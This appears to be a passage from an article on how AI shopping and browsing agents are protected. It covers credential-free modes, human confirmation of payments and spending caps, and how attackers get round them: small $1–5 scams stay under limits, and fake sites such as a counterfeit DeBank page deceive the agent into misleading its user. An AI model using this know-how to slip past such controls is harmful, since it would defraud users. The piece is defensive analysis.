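OpenAI's Atlas browser has a mode in which the agent works without the user's passwords and another that requires the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as payments. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper could not pay for stock itself, so it had to go through a human for every purchase. However, confirmation moves part of the decision to a person, who may be busy or believe the same false story as the agent.

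Attackers can also keep their requests within spending limits. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that scammers may choose sums of $1 to $5 so that payments don't trigger fraud alerts or exceed an agent's usual spending limit. A $5 cap protects each user from a large loss, but a scam that takes $3 from each of 10,000 agents still earns $30,000.

Limits on an agent's actions offer the least protection when the harm comes from its answer. If an agent tells its user that the fake DeBank site is genuine, the user may visit the site and enter a password. No restriction on the agent's actions would prevent this, because the agent hasn't sent any data or spent any money.
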